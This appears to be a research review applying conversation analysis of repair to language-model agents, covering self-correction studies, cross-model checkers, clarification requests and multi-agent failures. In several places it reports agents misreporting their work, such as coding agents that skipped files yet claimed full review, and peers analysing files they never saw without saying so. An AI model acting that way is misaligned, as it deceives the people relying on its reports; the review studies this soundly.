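1. **Questions between agents help when content is missing, ambiguous or garbled, but not when both agents share a false belief.** The author can supply what the recipient lacks only if the author has it. There is a complication, because a question may also make an author try again. Steven, the boy who counted "six, eleven, eight", got the number right after two queries, though nobody told him what it was. A fair test would therefore compare a peer's question with a plain instruction to reconsider. The prediction fails if questions correct shared false beliefs more often than that instruction does, when neither agent has new evidence.

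2. **Pointing at trouble and leaving the fix to its author is safer than supplying an answer.** A listener who queries a correct statement can be told that it was right, as the radio host did when a caller asked "As a teacher?" An agent that supplies a wrong replacement gives the author something to copy. "Safer" here means a lower corruption rate, the share of right answers that become wrong. It does not promise a higher correction rate, the share of wrong answers that become right, since some authors cannot fix their own mistakes. It would count against the prediction if equally reliable checkers corrupted no more right answers by supplying replacements than by asking questions.

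3. **Specific repair initiators work better than open ones.** A query about one figure tells the author what to re-examine and gives no reason to rewrite the rest. "Check your work" leaves the author to find the problem and invites changes anywhere. But a checker that can name the doubtful figure may simply know more, so an experiment should give the same checker the same evidence and vary only how precisely it points. If open requests then fix as many errors and introduce no more new ones, precision is not what matters. The prediction does not cover a wholly garbled message, where "Huh?" is the sensible response.

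4. **Needless challenges do harm.** A repair interrupts whatever the parties were doing. Schegloff and colleagues also note that people regularly use repair initiators as a prelude to disagreement, and hear them that way, so an author may back down from a correct answer after a harmless question. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right beforehand, *k* the correction rate and *c* the corruption rate. Challenging every answer changes accuracy by

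   (1 − a)k − ac.

If 80 per cent of answers are right, and challenges correct 30 per cent of the wrong ones but corrupt 10 per cent of the right ones, challenging every answer lowers accuracy by 2 points, because it gains 6 and loses 8. At those rates of correction and corruption, challenging every answer raises accuracy only when fewer than 75 per cent were right to begin with. This no longer holds if agents reliably keep their right answers when challenged, because a needless challenge then only takes extra time.

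5. **Trouble that agents miss in the next few turns seldom comes to light later.** People begin nearly all repairs within three turns, and Schegloff called third-position repair the "last structurally provided defense" of shared understanding. Agents may have a similar problem. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, made-up answers began when agents accepted faulty data on first contact, before any retry. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) points out that a claim can spread while a checker is still gathering evidence about it. On the other hand, agents can reread a full written record, which people in conversation cannot, so this is the least secure of the five. Errors that survive early checks may also be the hardest to spot, so a falling rate of detection would not be enough to confirm it. An experimenter could plant the same error in many exchanges and vary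 when a checker first sees it. If late checks catch and undo it as often as early ones, the prediction is wrong.

### The rival account

A simpler theory would explain much of this without conversation analysis. The theory is that a checker helps when it has information the author lacks or makes different mistakes from the author, and that the form of their conversation hardly matters.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the mathematics for two models that judge the same claims. Let *p₁* and *p₂* be the probabilities that each accepts a false claim, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The probability that both accept it is

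FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 4 per cent of the time, which is the rate of false agreement (FA). A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises that rate to 8.8 per cent. The second model's disagreement then exposes only 56 per cent of the first model's errors, instead of 80 per cent.

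Anchan and Sen (2026) assume a related formula for a checker in their model in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*. The checker catches a share *q*(1 − ρ) of errors, where *q* is the share it could catch in unrelated work and ρ now measures how far it depends on the work's author. A checker with a *q* of 80 per cent and a ρ of 0.5 would catch 40 per cent of errors.

There is good evidence that models' errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Studies differ on how much it helps to choose a checker from a different model family.

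Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, having models judge solutions to problems from nine benchmarks. They measured the gain from checking as the difference in accuracy between the solutions a checker accepted and all of the solver's solutions. The gain was smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when they checked solutions from other model families. Strong models were especially prone to accept wrong solutions from themselves or from models in their own family.

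Gorbett and colleagues found much less benefit from pairing models from different families. They tested 15 models with openly available weights, using probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one kind of probe, pairing across families cut the correlation between the models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another kind, false agreement was slightly higher across families than within them. The studies' results may differ because of their tasks. The checkers in Lu and colleagues' experiments read another model's solution, where a familiar style of reasoning could mislead them, whereas Gorbett and colleagues had both models judge the same fixed claims.

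Asking models about both a claim and its opposite can sometimes expose an error they share, even if nobody knows the truth. Gorbett and colleagues did this with pairs such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. After the researchers adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes, this method caught between 30 and 78 per cent of false agreements, depending on the dataset. It missed cases where both models consistently accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, as two agents would if they were sure that the weights were in kilograms.

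The rival account also needs a clear definition of information. Anchan and Sen discuss a theorem that no network of agents can outperform a single ideal decision maker with the same information. However, the ideal decision maker has unlimited capacity, while real models get worse as their contexts grow. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (2026) describes a critic that notices, without opening any new records, that a schedule exceeds capacity. The critic has done a calculation that the planner had not. If every successful checker is said to have had "information the author lacked", no result could refute the rival account. Researchers therefore need to specify the checker's advantage in advance, such as access to a particular file or a measured difference in errors.

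Both accounts predict that talk alone will do little to correct a firmly held false belief that two agents share. They differ over whether changing only the form of a checker's message, while its knowledge stays the same, changes the result. If asking and telling then produce the same corrections and the same damage, the rival account is enough to explain the results. If they don't, the checker's knowledge may determine whether a correction is available, and the form of the exchange may affect whether the author makes it.

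### Does repair need accountability?

Someone still has to raise the problem. In human conversation, people are answerable for what they say, and they generally want the joint activity to succeed. Albert and de Ruiter begin analyzing a repair by asking who is accountable for identifying the problem and who takes responsibility for solving it. The speaker who changed "waiter" to "waitress" also apologized. An AI agent that relays or writes messages for others has, in Abbaschian's words, "no social reason to hesitate", so it may carry on with a message it has not understood.

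Some agents behave as if nobody will hold them accountable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68 per cent of runs. In 80 per cent of those runs, they claimed to have reviewed everything or did not disclose that they had skipped files. People skip parts of reviews too, and without a human comparison we can't tell from these figures whether a lack of accountability was the cause.

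The structure of repair might still work without the motives behind it. The preference for self-correction comes from the order in which people get chances to speak, and software can impose a similar order. A designer could require an agent to list any unclear references in a message before acting on it, and prevent the agent that wrote the message from moving on until it has answered.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) takes a structural approach of this kind. It reduces a group of agents to roles, local checks and message channels, then examines what the group can recover through its architecture. The analysis does not require agents to care about the result. But as Anchan and Sen point out, the theory covers only missing output, as when an agent gives no answer, a checker returns nothing or a message gets lost. It does not cover confidently wrong messages, or failures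 that agents share because of their training. An obligation to answer questions can replace accountability when an agent can see that something is missing, but an agent that receives a wrong message that looks complete still needs some reason to question it.

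## Can a language model find and fix its own errors unprompted?

In human conversation, speakers catch most problems in their own speech before a listener has to raise them. Researchers usually test whether language models do the same by studying intrinsic self-correction, in which a model reviews its own answer without outside help.

To fix a mistake in the fourth of ten steps, a model has to notice that something is wrong, identify the fourth step as the source, and correct it. Models can often do one of these things but fail at another.

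### Taking away the answer key

Several papers in 2023 reported that models improved their answers by reviewing them. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated such reviews with and without an answer key. They used the key to stop the review as soon as the model's answer was right. Without it, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

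| Model and test | First answer | Review with answer key | Two reviews without key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, questions needing several facts | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, questions needing several facts | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

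With the answer key, the model kept every right answer and retried only the wrong ones, so accuracy could not fall. Without it, accuracy fell in all six cases. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the maths problems, and when it changed an answer, it made a right one wrong more often than it corrected a wrong one. Its large drop in accuracy on the common-sense test probably came from the multiple-choice format. The wrong options often look relevant, and a request to review nudges the model towards another option. Some of GPT-4's drops are small for a sample of 100 or 200 questions, but its accuracy fell on every test.

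Huang and colleagues also found that some gains from self-review came from poor initial instructions. In one earlier experiment, a model had to write text containing certain words, and reviewing its own text raised its score from 44 to 67. When Huang and colleagues wrote clearer instructions for the first attempt, that attempt scored 81.8, and reviewing it lowered the score to 75.1.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found the same problems across the field. One method used the answer key to avoid changing correct answers. Another based its feedback on whether the answer matched the key. Studies of toxic text often asked for harmless writing only at the review stage, and one paper put wrong examples in its instructions for the first attempt. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no major study had shown a model correcting itself on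 general tasks by prompting alone under fair conditions. They made an exception for tasks where checking is much easier than answering, such as listing politicians born in New York, because a model can check each name separately.

### Noticing, locating and fixing

Kamoi and colleagues concluded that models could improve an answer when someone reliably told them what was wrong with it, but could not work that out themselves. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues provided the clearest early evidence in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (2023). They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to puzzles such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. Human annotators with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly about where the mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, found the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was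 none, only 53 per cent of the time.

Tyen and colleagues then gave PaLM 2 the true location of its first mistake and had it redo the solution from there. It fixed between 18 and 44 per cent of its wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, and turned at most 11 per cent of its right answers into wrong ones. When it restarted from a random place instead, it fixed 5 to 22 per cent. So part of the benefit came from just trying again, but knowing the location at least doubled the gain on most puzzles.

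GPT-4 was looking for PaLM 2's mistakes here, not its own, so its poor score isn't evidence that models are especially bad at finding their own errors. Solving problems well also doesn't guarantee that a model can spot mistakes. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) describes models that do well on maths problems but struggle to find the first wrong step in a student's solution.

Models that are better at noticing their errors are also not always better at fixing them. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) tested three older models on their own wrong answers to maths problems. GPT-3.5 recognized 82 per cent of its wrong solutions as wrong but fixed only 27 per cent. Claude 3 Haiku recognized 10 per cent and fixed 29 per cent, presumably because it solved some problems afresh without noticing a mistake. However, this part of the experiment used only wrong solutions, so a model that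 called every solution wrong would have got a perfect score for noticing errors.

Li also gave the models their own guesses about where the error was as hints. The hints roughly halved the share of errors that GPT-3.5 and Claude fixed. In the paper's results, DeepSeek's corrections rose from 5 to 8 out of 30, although Li writes that the hints hurt all three models. This qualifies the prediction that specific repair initiators work better than open ones, since a hint that points to the wrong place may be worse than no hint.

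Layout affects locating too. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, had eight models write their reasoning as separate steps, each containing one observation, calculation or deduction. When asked where a wrong solution first went astray, the models picked the first faulty step or an earlier one in 36 to 90 per cent of cases, compared with 17 to 67 per cent when the reasoning ran together. Restarting from a point before the first error made success 2.7 times as likely. (Three Claude models decided where the first errors were, so these figures depend on their judgment.)

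The same models still had trouble detecting their own errors. When they checked their answers without help, they flagged 76 per cent of the wrong ones but also 25 per cent of the right ones. The full procedure corrected 10.8 per cent of wrong answers and made 3.9 per cent of right ones wrong. At those rates, reviewing every answer raises accuracy only if fewer than about 73 per cent were right to begin with.

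### The blind spot

These experiments leave open whether a model misses its own error because it lacks the knowledge or because it doesn't use what it knows. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) separated these explanations by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which chat software labels separately. For example, Tsui asked what 1 + 1 is and inserted "The answer is 3" in one of the two places. A model that corrects the user but doesn't correct the same error in its own reply has the knowledge and isn't using it.

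Tsui measured the gap as

B = 1 − P(right answer | error in the model's reply) / P(right answer | error in the user's message).

A model that recovers from 80 per cent of errors in the user's message but only 20 per cent in its own reply has a blind spot of 75 per cent. Across 14 openly available models without specific reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent. The errors ranged from trivial slips to genuine mistakes in long mathematical solutions. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4 per cent.

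Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average. The word contains no information about the mistake and works rather like the "er" in "ha-, er, unhappy". Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which mostly show polished answers. At least half the examples in typical collections contain no "Wait", "But" or similar word. Training one small model on 5,306 examples that contained corrections cut its blind spot by 76 per cent.

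Every item in Tsui's test contained an error, so the test could not show how often "Wait" makes a model abandon a right answer. Errors in the user's message and errors in the model's own reply also differ in more than who seems to be speaking. After an error in the user's message, the model starts a fresh reply and may simply solve the problem again, while after an error in its own reply it may be about to stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate these effects, and attributes the gap to conversational role rather than authorship. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) offers some evidence that labels matter, since labelling a text as the model's own or another's changed its ratings, while actual authorship made no significant difference.

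The effect was also much smaller for errors that models had made themselves. When Tsui moved those errors into the user's message, the models caught between 4.3 and 10.8 per cent of them, so they had the knowledge to catch these errors but had let them stand. They may have been unable to catch the rest in any position. The 64.5 per cent figure therefore shows that position matters, but it greatly overstates how many real errors a second reader with the same knowledge would catch.

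### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer. Developers train many of them by reinforcement learning, which rewards working that leads to a right answer, and train others on working copied from such models. Tsui found little or no blind spot in reasoning models. Qwen3-32B can run with its reasoning mode on or off. When its own reply contained an error, it reached the right answer 5 per cent of the time with the mode off, 79 per cent with "Wait" added, and 89 per cent with the mode on.

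*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes reactive correction, which follows a visible contradiction or failed check, from proactive correction, in which a model flags a step as possibly wrong although it has caused no visible problem. Proactive correction appeared consistently in reasoning models but was largely absent in ordinary models.

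*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results. It examined 3,427 attempts at maths problems by each of eight reasoning models, looking at what the models did after first reaching a possible answer. More than 90 per cent of the later checks confirmed the existing answer, and usually fewer than 2 per cent turned a wrong answer into a right one. The checks took up 17 to 48 per cent of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

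Reasoning models may still be able to correct themselves despite those figures. If most first answers are right, most accurate checks will confirm them. Kang and colleagues also counted only what came after the first possible answer, so they missed any error that a model caught before reaching it. That is like counting only the repairs speakers make after a turn in conversation, when they make most of their repairs during the turn. Some corrections also don't appear in the text. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes into models' working and found cases where the final answer was right even though the mistake ran through all the remaining steps with no stated correction.

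Newer models can also gain from reviewing a finished answer, but the results vary widely. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 openly available models, some trained for reasoning, on up to three tasks each. Reviewing lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task. Four of Zhang's results show why. The last column, calculated from his counts, gives the starting accuracy above which reviewing lowers accuracy, given the model's correction and corruption rates.

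| Model and test | Right at first | Correction rate | Corruption rate | Change in accuracy | Harmful above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school maths | 17% | 35% | 19% | +25.5 points | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (reasoning), school maths | 80% | 48% | 4% | +6.5 points | 92% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, yes/no reading questions | 86% | 21% | 1% | +1.7 points | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, yes/no reading questions | 89% | 35% | 5% | −1.1 points | 87% |

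The small Llama model gained the most accuracy because it had so many wrong answers to fix, even though it changed nearly a fifth of its right answers to wrong ones. The large one did this to a much smaller share of its right answers, but it still lost accuracy because it had so few wrong ones to fix.

Whether a language model can correct itself depends as much on the kind of task as on the model. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on logic puzzles that required finding true-or-false values to satisfy a list of conditions. Such puzzles are hard to solve but easy to check. Having the models review their own answers removed about two thirds of the errors on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed 74 per cent of its wrong answers and did not change any right answers to wrong ones.

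On very difficult multiple-choice questions, the same model fixed only 12 per cent of its wrong answers and changed 77 per cent of its few right answers to wrong ones. Its overall score rose slightly, from 11 to 13.5 per cent, but it seems to have been guessing again more than correcting itself.

The claim that models cannot correct their own reasoning no longer holds. Reasoning models catch errors as they work, and many models improve finished answers when they can easily check them. Huang and colleagues' narrower finding has held up better, since a general request to review an answer still does harm when the model can't tell whether the answer was right. None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, which may spoil fewer right answers. Those models also make fewer errors to begin with, so a review has less to fix.

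Training can improve a model's ability to check itself, but the type of training matters. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a 2024 finding that models trained on examples of corrections could learn to fix the errors of the model they started from but not their own new errors. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training models directly to check solutions made them much better at judging their own solutions and those of other models. Such training usually needs problems with known answers. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) used such problems to train models to make real corrections instead of superficial checks, but notes that these models may sometimes "correct" valid steps.

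### Tests, tools and proof checkers

Software can detect some of a model's errors. If an agent writes a program and a test fails, the agent learns that something is wrong without having to question its own work. An error message may also give the line, so the agent only has to fix the error. Kamoi and colleagues found wide agreement that models improve their answers when they have reliable external feedback, such as the results of running their code.

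Some experiments let a model search the web only when it reviewed its answer, although searching could have improved the first attempt too. The gain in these experiments is therefore evidence that searching helps, not that reviewing does.

Proof checkers are stricter than most tests. Lean is a language for writing mathematics, and its checker examines every step of a proof. *Ax-Prover* (2025) describes a system where one agent writes Lean proofs and another accepts them only if Lean reports no serious errors and the proof contains no placeholders for missing steps. The first agent can use the same checker, but it sometimes runs out of steps or stops while errors remain. The second agent doesn't need better mathematical judgment than the first, because its job is to make sure each proof is checked before it is accepted.

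These tools only check what someone has asked them to check. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what the mathematician meant. A test for the freight program would pass if the test's author also believed the weights were in kilograms.

### The job for a second agent

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) comes close to the human division of labour. Its developers trained one model to write mathematical proofs and another to find flaws in them. When the first model wrote and assessed a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even if the second easily found flaws. It could improve the proof after outside feedback, so it made sense for another party to signal the trouble and for the first model to fix it. The developers then rewarded the first model for reporting its errors, so that it would assess its own proofs more accurately.

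Having a separate copy of a model check its work may not be enough to catch its errors. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving open problems in mathematics, reports that a model checking its own proof in the same session tended to accept it. In their earliest attempts, the developers had the same model check proofs in a separate session, without access to the earlier reasoning, but it still often missed subtle flaws. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that checkers from another model family help more.

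The blind spot alone is therefore a weak reason to add another agent. If a model misses an error only because the error is in its own output, a developer can present that output as a user's message or append "Wait" to it. Reasoning models often need neither. A second agent is more useful if it makes different mistakes, has been trained to check work, or can open a file that the first agent has not seen. It doesn't have to supply the correction, because a model that cannot find its own error can often fix it once told where it is.

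## Do language models say so when they have not understood?

A listener who has not understood can ask, guess, or carry on and hope the problem clears up. In the twelve-language study, someone asked roughly every 1.4 minutes. Language models ask much less often than their situation seems to call for, both with human users and with other agents, although the rate depends heavily on their instructions and the software that runs them.

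### Models and their users

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compared three sets of English conversations. WildChat and Bing Chat record people using OpenAI's models. In MultiWOZ, both parties were people, one playing an automated assistant.

The researchers labelled each turn by how it contributed to mutual understanding. In a clarification, the speaker tries to settle what the other party meant. In a follow-up, the speaker takes the previous turn as understood and asks for something more, such as a longer story. Their "repair" is close to Schegloff's third-position repair, as when a user sees the model's code and says they meant JavaScript, not Python.

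GPT-4o-mini did most of the labelling. To check its labels, three of the researchers labelled ten conversations from each set by hand. At first they often disagreed about whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up. After they discussed the cases and labelled them again, their average kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.71. The model's labels had an F1 score of 0.75 when compared with theirs. F1 takes into account both missed cases and false alarms, and both measures have a maximum of 1.

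| | People with models | People with people |
|---|---|---|
| Users' turns that clarify | 6% | 3% |
| Assistants' turns that clarify | 2% | 2% |
| Users' follow-ups for each one by an assistant | 15.6 | 1.7 |
| Assistants' turns that answer more than the user asked | 45% | 5% |
| Users' turns that repair or restate (two labels added) | 23% | 7% |

Shaikh and colleagues conclude that people ask for clarification three times as often as models and follow up sixteen times as often. But this compares users with assistants, who have different jobs. The people who played the assistant asked for clarification in 2 per cent of their turns, the same rate as the models. The tasks differed, so the match may be a coincidence, but the threefold gap is only weak evidence that a person in the model's place would have asked more often.

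The other rows show that users had to correct or restate themselves far more often with models than with people, so the models had many occasions to ask for clarification. The models often wrote long answers that anticipated what the user might want next. A model can easily cover several possibilities at once, but someone then has to read the whole answer, and if the reader is another agent, the answer fills up that agent's context.

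Misunderstandings also tended to follow one another. In WildChat, 12 per cent of users' first turns dealt with a misunderstanding, compared with 30 per cent of turns that followed another such turn. In Bing Chat, the figures were 8 and 32 per cent. Early failures therefore predict later ones and may also cause them, but the same pattern would appear if some requests were harder to explain than others.

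To test models directly, Shaikh and colleagues built RIFTS, a set of 1,740 opening requests from WildChat. They trained a program to forecast what a user would do next, and picked requests for which its forecast was confident and correct. If the user had gone on to correct or clarify something, a model's first reply had to include a clarifying question to be scored as right. If the user had gone on to ask for more, the reply had to include a follow-up question. For the remaining requests, the reply only had to answer the request.

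GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and four other models scored 23 per cent on average, below the 33 per cent expected from choosing at random. They nearly always answered without asking a question. They were right on 96 per cent of the requests that needed no question, but asked the appropriate kind of question for only 2 per cent of the others. The scoring is open to dispute, though. One of the requests that supposedly needs clarification is "What causes tailbone pain?", and many people would prefer a list of causes to a question.

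### Asking often and asking well

*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) compared models with people on a building task in a Minecraft-like world. An Architect, who can see the target structure but cannot touch the blocks, types instructions to a Builder, who places them. The researchers took 100 conversations between people, found the points where somebody had asked a question or where a phrase was ambiguous, and had models write the next turn.

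The people asked 182 clarification questions and 218 questions to confirm something, but almost none concerned an ambiguous "this" or "that". Many such ambiguities were harmless. When an Architect says "that's perfect", nobody needs to know exactly what "that" covers. People instead asked about the task ("what color blocks?"), or guessed, placed some blocks and asked "like that?" None of the models placed blocks on a guess and then asked if they were right.

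Models sometimes asked for clarification where people had not. One Architect told the Builder to do "the same thing on the other side". The human Builder went ahead and later had to make extensive revisions. A model given the same instruction asked whether it meant mirroring the blocks across a particular plane, which might have prevented those revisions.

The models' totals are less impressive given what the models asked about. In 16 places, a phrase could refer to two or more things in the block world.

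| Builder | Questions asked in the whole test | Relevant questions at the 16 ambiguous phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 276 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 278 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 354 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 383 | 5 |

The human Builders asked about none of the 16. However, the models' instructions required them to include a question if anything was potentially unclear, so the totals do not show how often the models would ask on their own. One person judged relevance, and nobody measured whether the questions would have helped.

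The human Builders often had good reason not to ask before acting. A wrong guess misplaced only a few blocks, and the Architect could see the mistake at once and soon correct it when the Builder asked "like that?" An agent that is about to send an email, or whose partner cannot see its work, has more reason to ask first. Counting questions does not show whether each one was needed or whether the agent failed to ask when it should have. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes a benchmark, HiL-Bench, that penalises both needless questions and failures to ask for help.

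Whether its partner could see the work did affect how often GPT-4.1 asked questions, but in the wrong direction. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) paired 40 people with the model. A Helper saw a pattern of four puzzle pieces and told a Worker which of 24 similar pieces to place, and where. In half of the pairs, the Helper could also see the Worker's board.

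Earlier experiments found that pairs of people ask for more clarification when they lose the shared view, but GPT-4.1, as the Worker, asked for less. Its human partners also made fewer repairs, and these pairs completed fewer puzzles correctly. A Helper who shared the Worker's view could spot a misplaced piece without being asked. When the view wasn't shared, a question was often the only way to expose the mistake, and the model mostly accepted its instructions and moved on. The experiment tested one model from 2025, with ten people in each arrangement.

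### Two agents in one room

Two agents with different information have a better reason to ask questions than a chatbot that receives a vague request. In *Communicating about Space*, Sikarwar, Mishra and colleagues (2026) gave each of two agents a picture of the same room from a different position. One agent, the Answerer, also received a question, such as how many shelves the room contained or the direction of an object that only the other agent, the Helper, could see. The two could exchange up to ten rounds of messages before the Answerer chose an answer. Both agents ran on the same model. Pairs of university students did 250 of the 1,250 questions through a similar chat window.

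The students got 95 per cent right, while the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, got 72 per cent on the same questions. Over the full set, Qwen3-VL-32B, the best openly available model, got 52 per cent, where guessing would have scored about 30. Models did best at naming an object that appeared in both pictures, with Gemini 3 Pro scoring 92 per cent, GPT-5.2 77 and Qwen 67. When they had to judge whether a map of the whole room was correct, even the strongest model did little better than a coin toss, while students scored 94 per cent.

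Much of the pairs' error comes from difficulty with spatial reasoning rather than conversation. Gemini 3 Flash scored 78 per cent when one model saw both pictures and answered alone, compared with 68 per cent as a pair. Qwen scored 65 per cent alone and 53 per cent as a pair. By subtraction, splitting the pictures between two agents accounts for between a quarter and a third of the pairs' errors.

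Sikarwar and colleagues also measured how often pairs recovered after their reasoning had gone wrong. Gemini 3 Flash acted as judge. It received both pictures, the question, the right answer and the full conversation, and sorted each conversation into one of three groups: no wrong path, a wrong path that the pair corrected, or a wrong path that they never corrected. The researchers judged each conversation twice and kept only those where the two verdicts agreed. The repair rate is then

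R = recovered / (recovered + unrecovered).

Student pairs recovered in 79 per cent of the conversations that went wrong. Gemini 3 Pro recovered in 28 per cent, the best rate among the models, and Qwen in 8 per cent.

The gap is large, but the measure has problems. The judge had the right answer, and its instructions linked an unrecovered path to a wrong final answer, so the repair rate partly measures accuracy again. The human rate also comes from few cases, because students got only about 12 questions wrong. If every unrecovered path ended in a wrong answer, at most about 58 of their conversations went wrong at any point. The judge also did not record whether a recovery began with a partner's question or with an agent catching its own mistake, so the repair rate is weak evidence about other-initiated repair.

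The researchers read transcripts of 150 of Gemini 3 Pro's failed conversations and attributed 46 per cent of the errors to trouble matching objects between the two pictures. In one conversation, the Helper mentioned a "dark brown door to the left of that shelf", which was not specific enough to identify the door. A person would probably have asked "Which shelf?" In another, an agent did report a mismatch: "My white cabinet does not match your description." This did not help, because the pair didn't work out the reason for the mismatch and treated one cabinet as two.

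Students used about 200 words per conversation, while pairs of models used 438 on average. The students settled early on a few objects that both could see and then talked about those, but Gemini 3 Pro kept introducing new objects.

### Silence in failed teams

The agents in the room task only had to talk to each other, whereas *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied teams with other work to do. It collected 1,642 traces, the records of what agents wrote and did, from seven frameworks for building agent teams. Human experts read a sample closely, identified 14 kinds of failure and refined the definitions until they agreed well (kappa 0.88). A language model then applied this scheme, called MAST, to the full collection, and its agreement with the experts was also good (kappa 0.77).

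*Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) reproduces a breakdown of failures in which failing to ask for clarification made up 6.8 per cent of the total. Ignoring another agent's input made up 1.9 per cent, and withholding information 0.85 per cent. Repeating steps (15.7 per cent) and acting in a way that did not match the agent's own reasoning (13.2 per cent) were more common.

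Silence between agents may be a bigger problem than these figures suggest, because a missing question is hard to count. An annotator has to decide that there should have been one. If an agent guesses instead of asking and the guess sends the team off course, the annotator may well record the later derailment instead. In one case from Cemri and colleagues' collection, an agent that handled a phone app knew what kind of username the login needed but did not tell the agent supervising it. The supervisor's attempts to log in kept failing, and it did not ask why. This case involves both withholding information and failing to ask, and a question from the supervisor would have resolved both.

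The rates also depend on the task. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applies MAST to small models on problems that include pooling private facts, and reports withholding in 18.5 per cent of conversations. This is not directly comparable with the 0.85 per cent, which is a share of failures, but it shows that withholding is not rare everywhere. Pitre and colleagues, using their own categories, found 1,390 traces in which an agent misunderstood the task or reasoned badly. In 764 of them, an agent had guessed or made an unsupported assumption. In some of these cases, though not all, the agent must have guessed instead of asking a question that somebody could have answered.

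### Agents in late 2026

Cemri and colleagues' traces date from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, October 2026) reports on more than 2,500 runs with much stronger models: Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. Each agent worked for a different person or organisation and had files that the others could not see. Any agent could look up the others in a directory and message them.

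Agents often contacted nobody. The wording of the task best predicted whether they would contact a peer. They wrote to the peer if the task named the documents it held, but tended to work around missing information if they had to discover for themselves that it was missing.

Some of these agents had evidently noticed that something was missing. One wrote its draft without the missing material, "treating the available records as the drafting basis". Another, working on an antitrust case, listed an expert report and a spreadsheet as "Not reviewed because not provided". Peers that it had never contacted had both files. The agent signaled trouble only in its final report, when the peers who could have fixed it were no longer involved.

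Agents also asked peers to analyse files that were on the sender's own machine. Some peers replied as a person might, saying "I do NOT hold the prime contract" and that the documents were probably with the sender. Others based an analysis on what their instructions led them to assume, without mentioning that they had never seen the files. These peers made the same mistake as the agent that created an empty file for 93 contacts, although their models were at least a generation newer.

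Some agents did much better. Before filing a contract, one sent its counterpart what was effectively a restricted offer, "Confirming the terms as I will file them", so that the two copies would match line by line.

No agent in any of the runs checked a peer's factual claim against a source. One agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched pages another way. No agent challenged claims of this kind or tried again.

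Shekkizhar and colleagues designed their scenarios to expose failures and do not report how often questions went unasked overall. Their runs are good evidence that stronger models still fail to ask such questions, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Recognising a partner's signal

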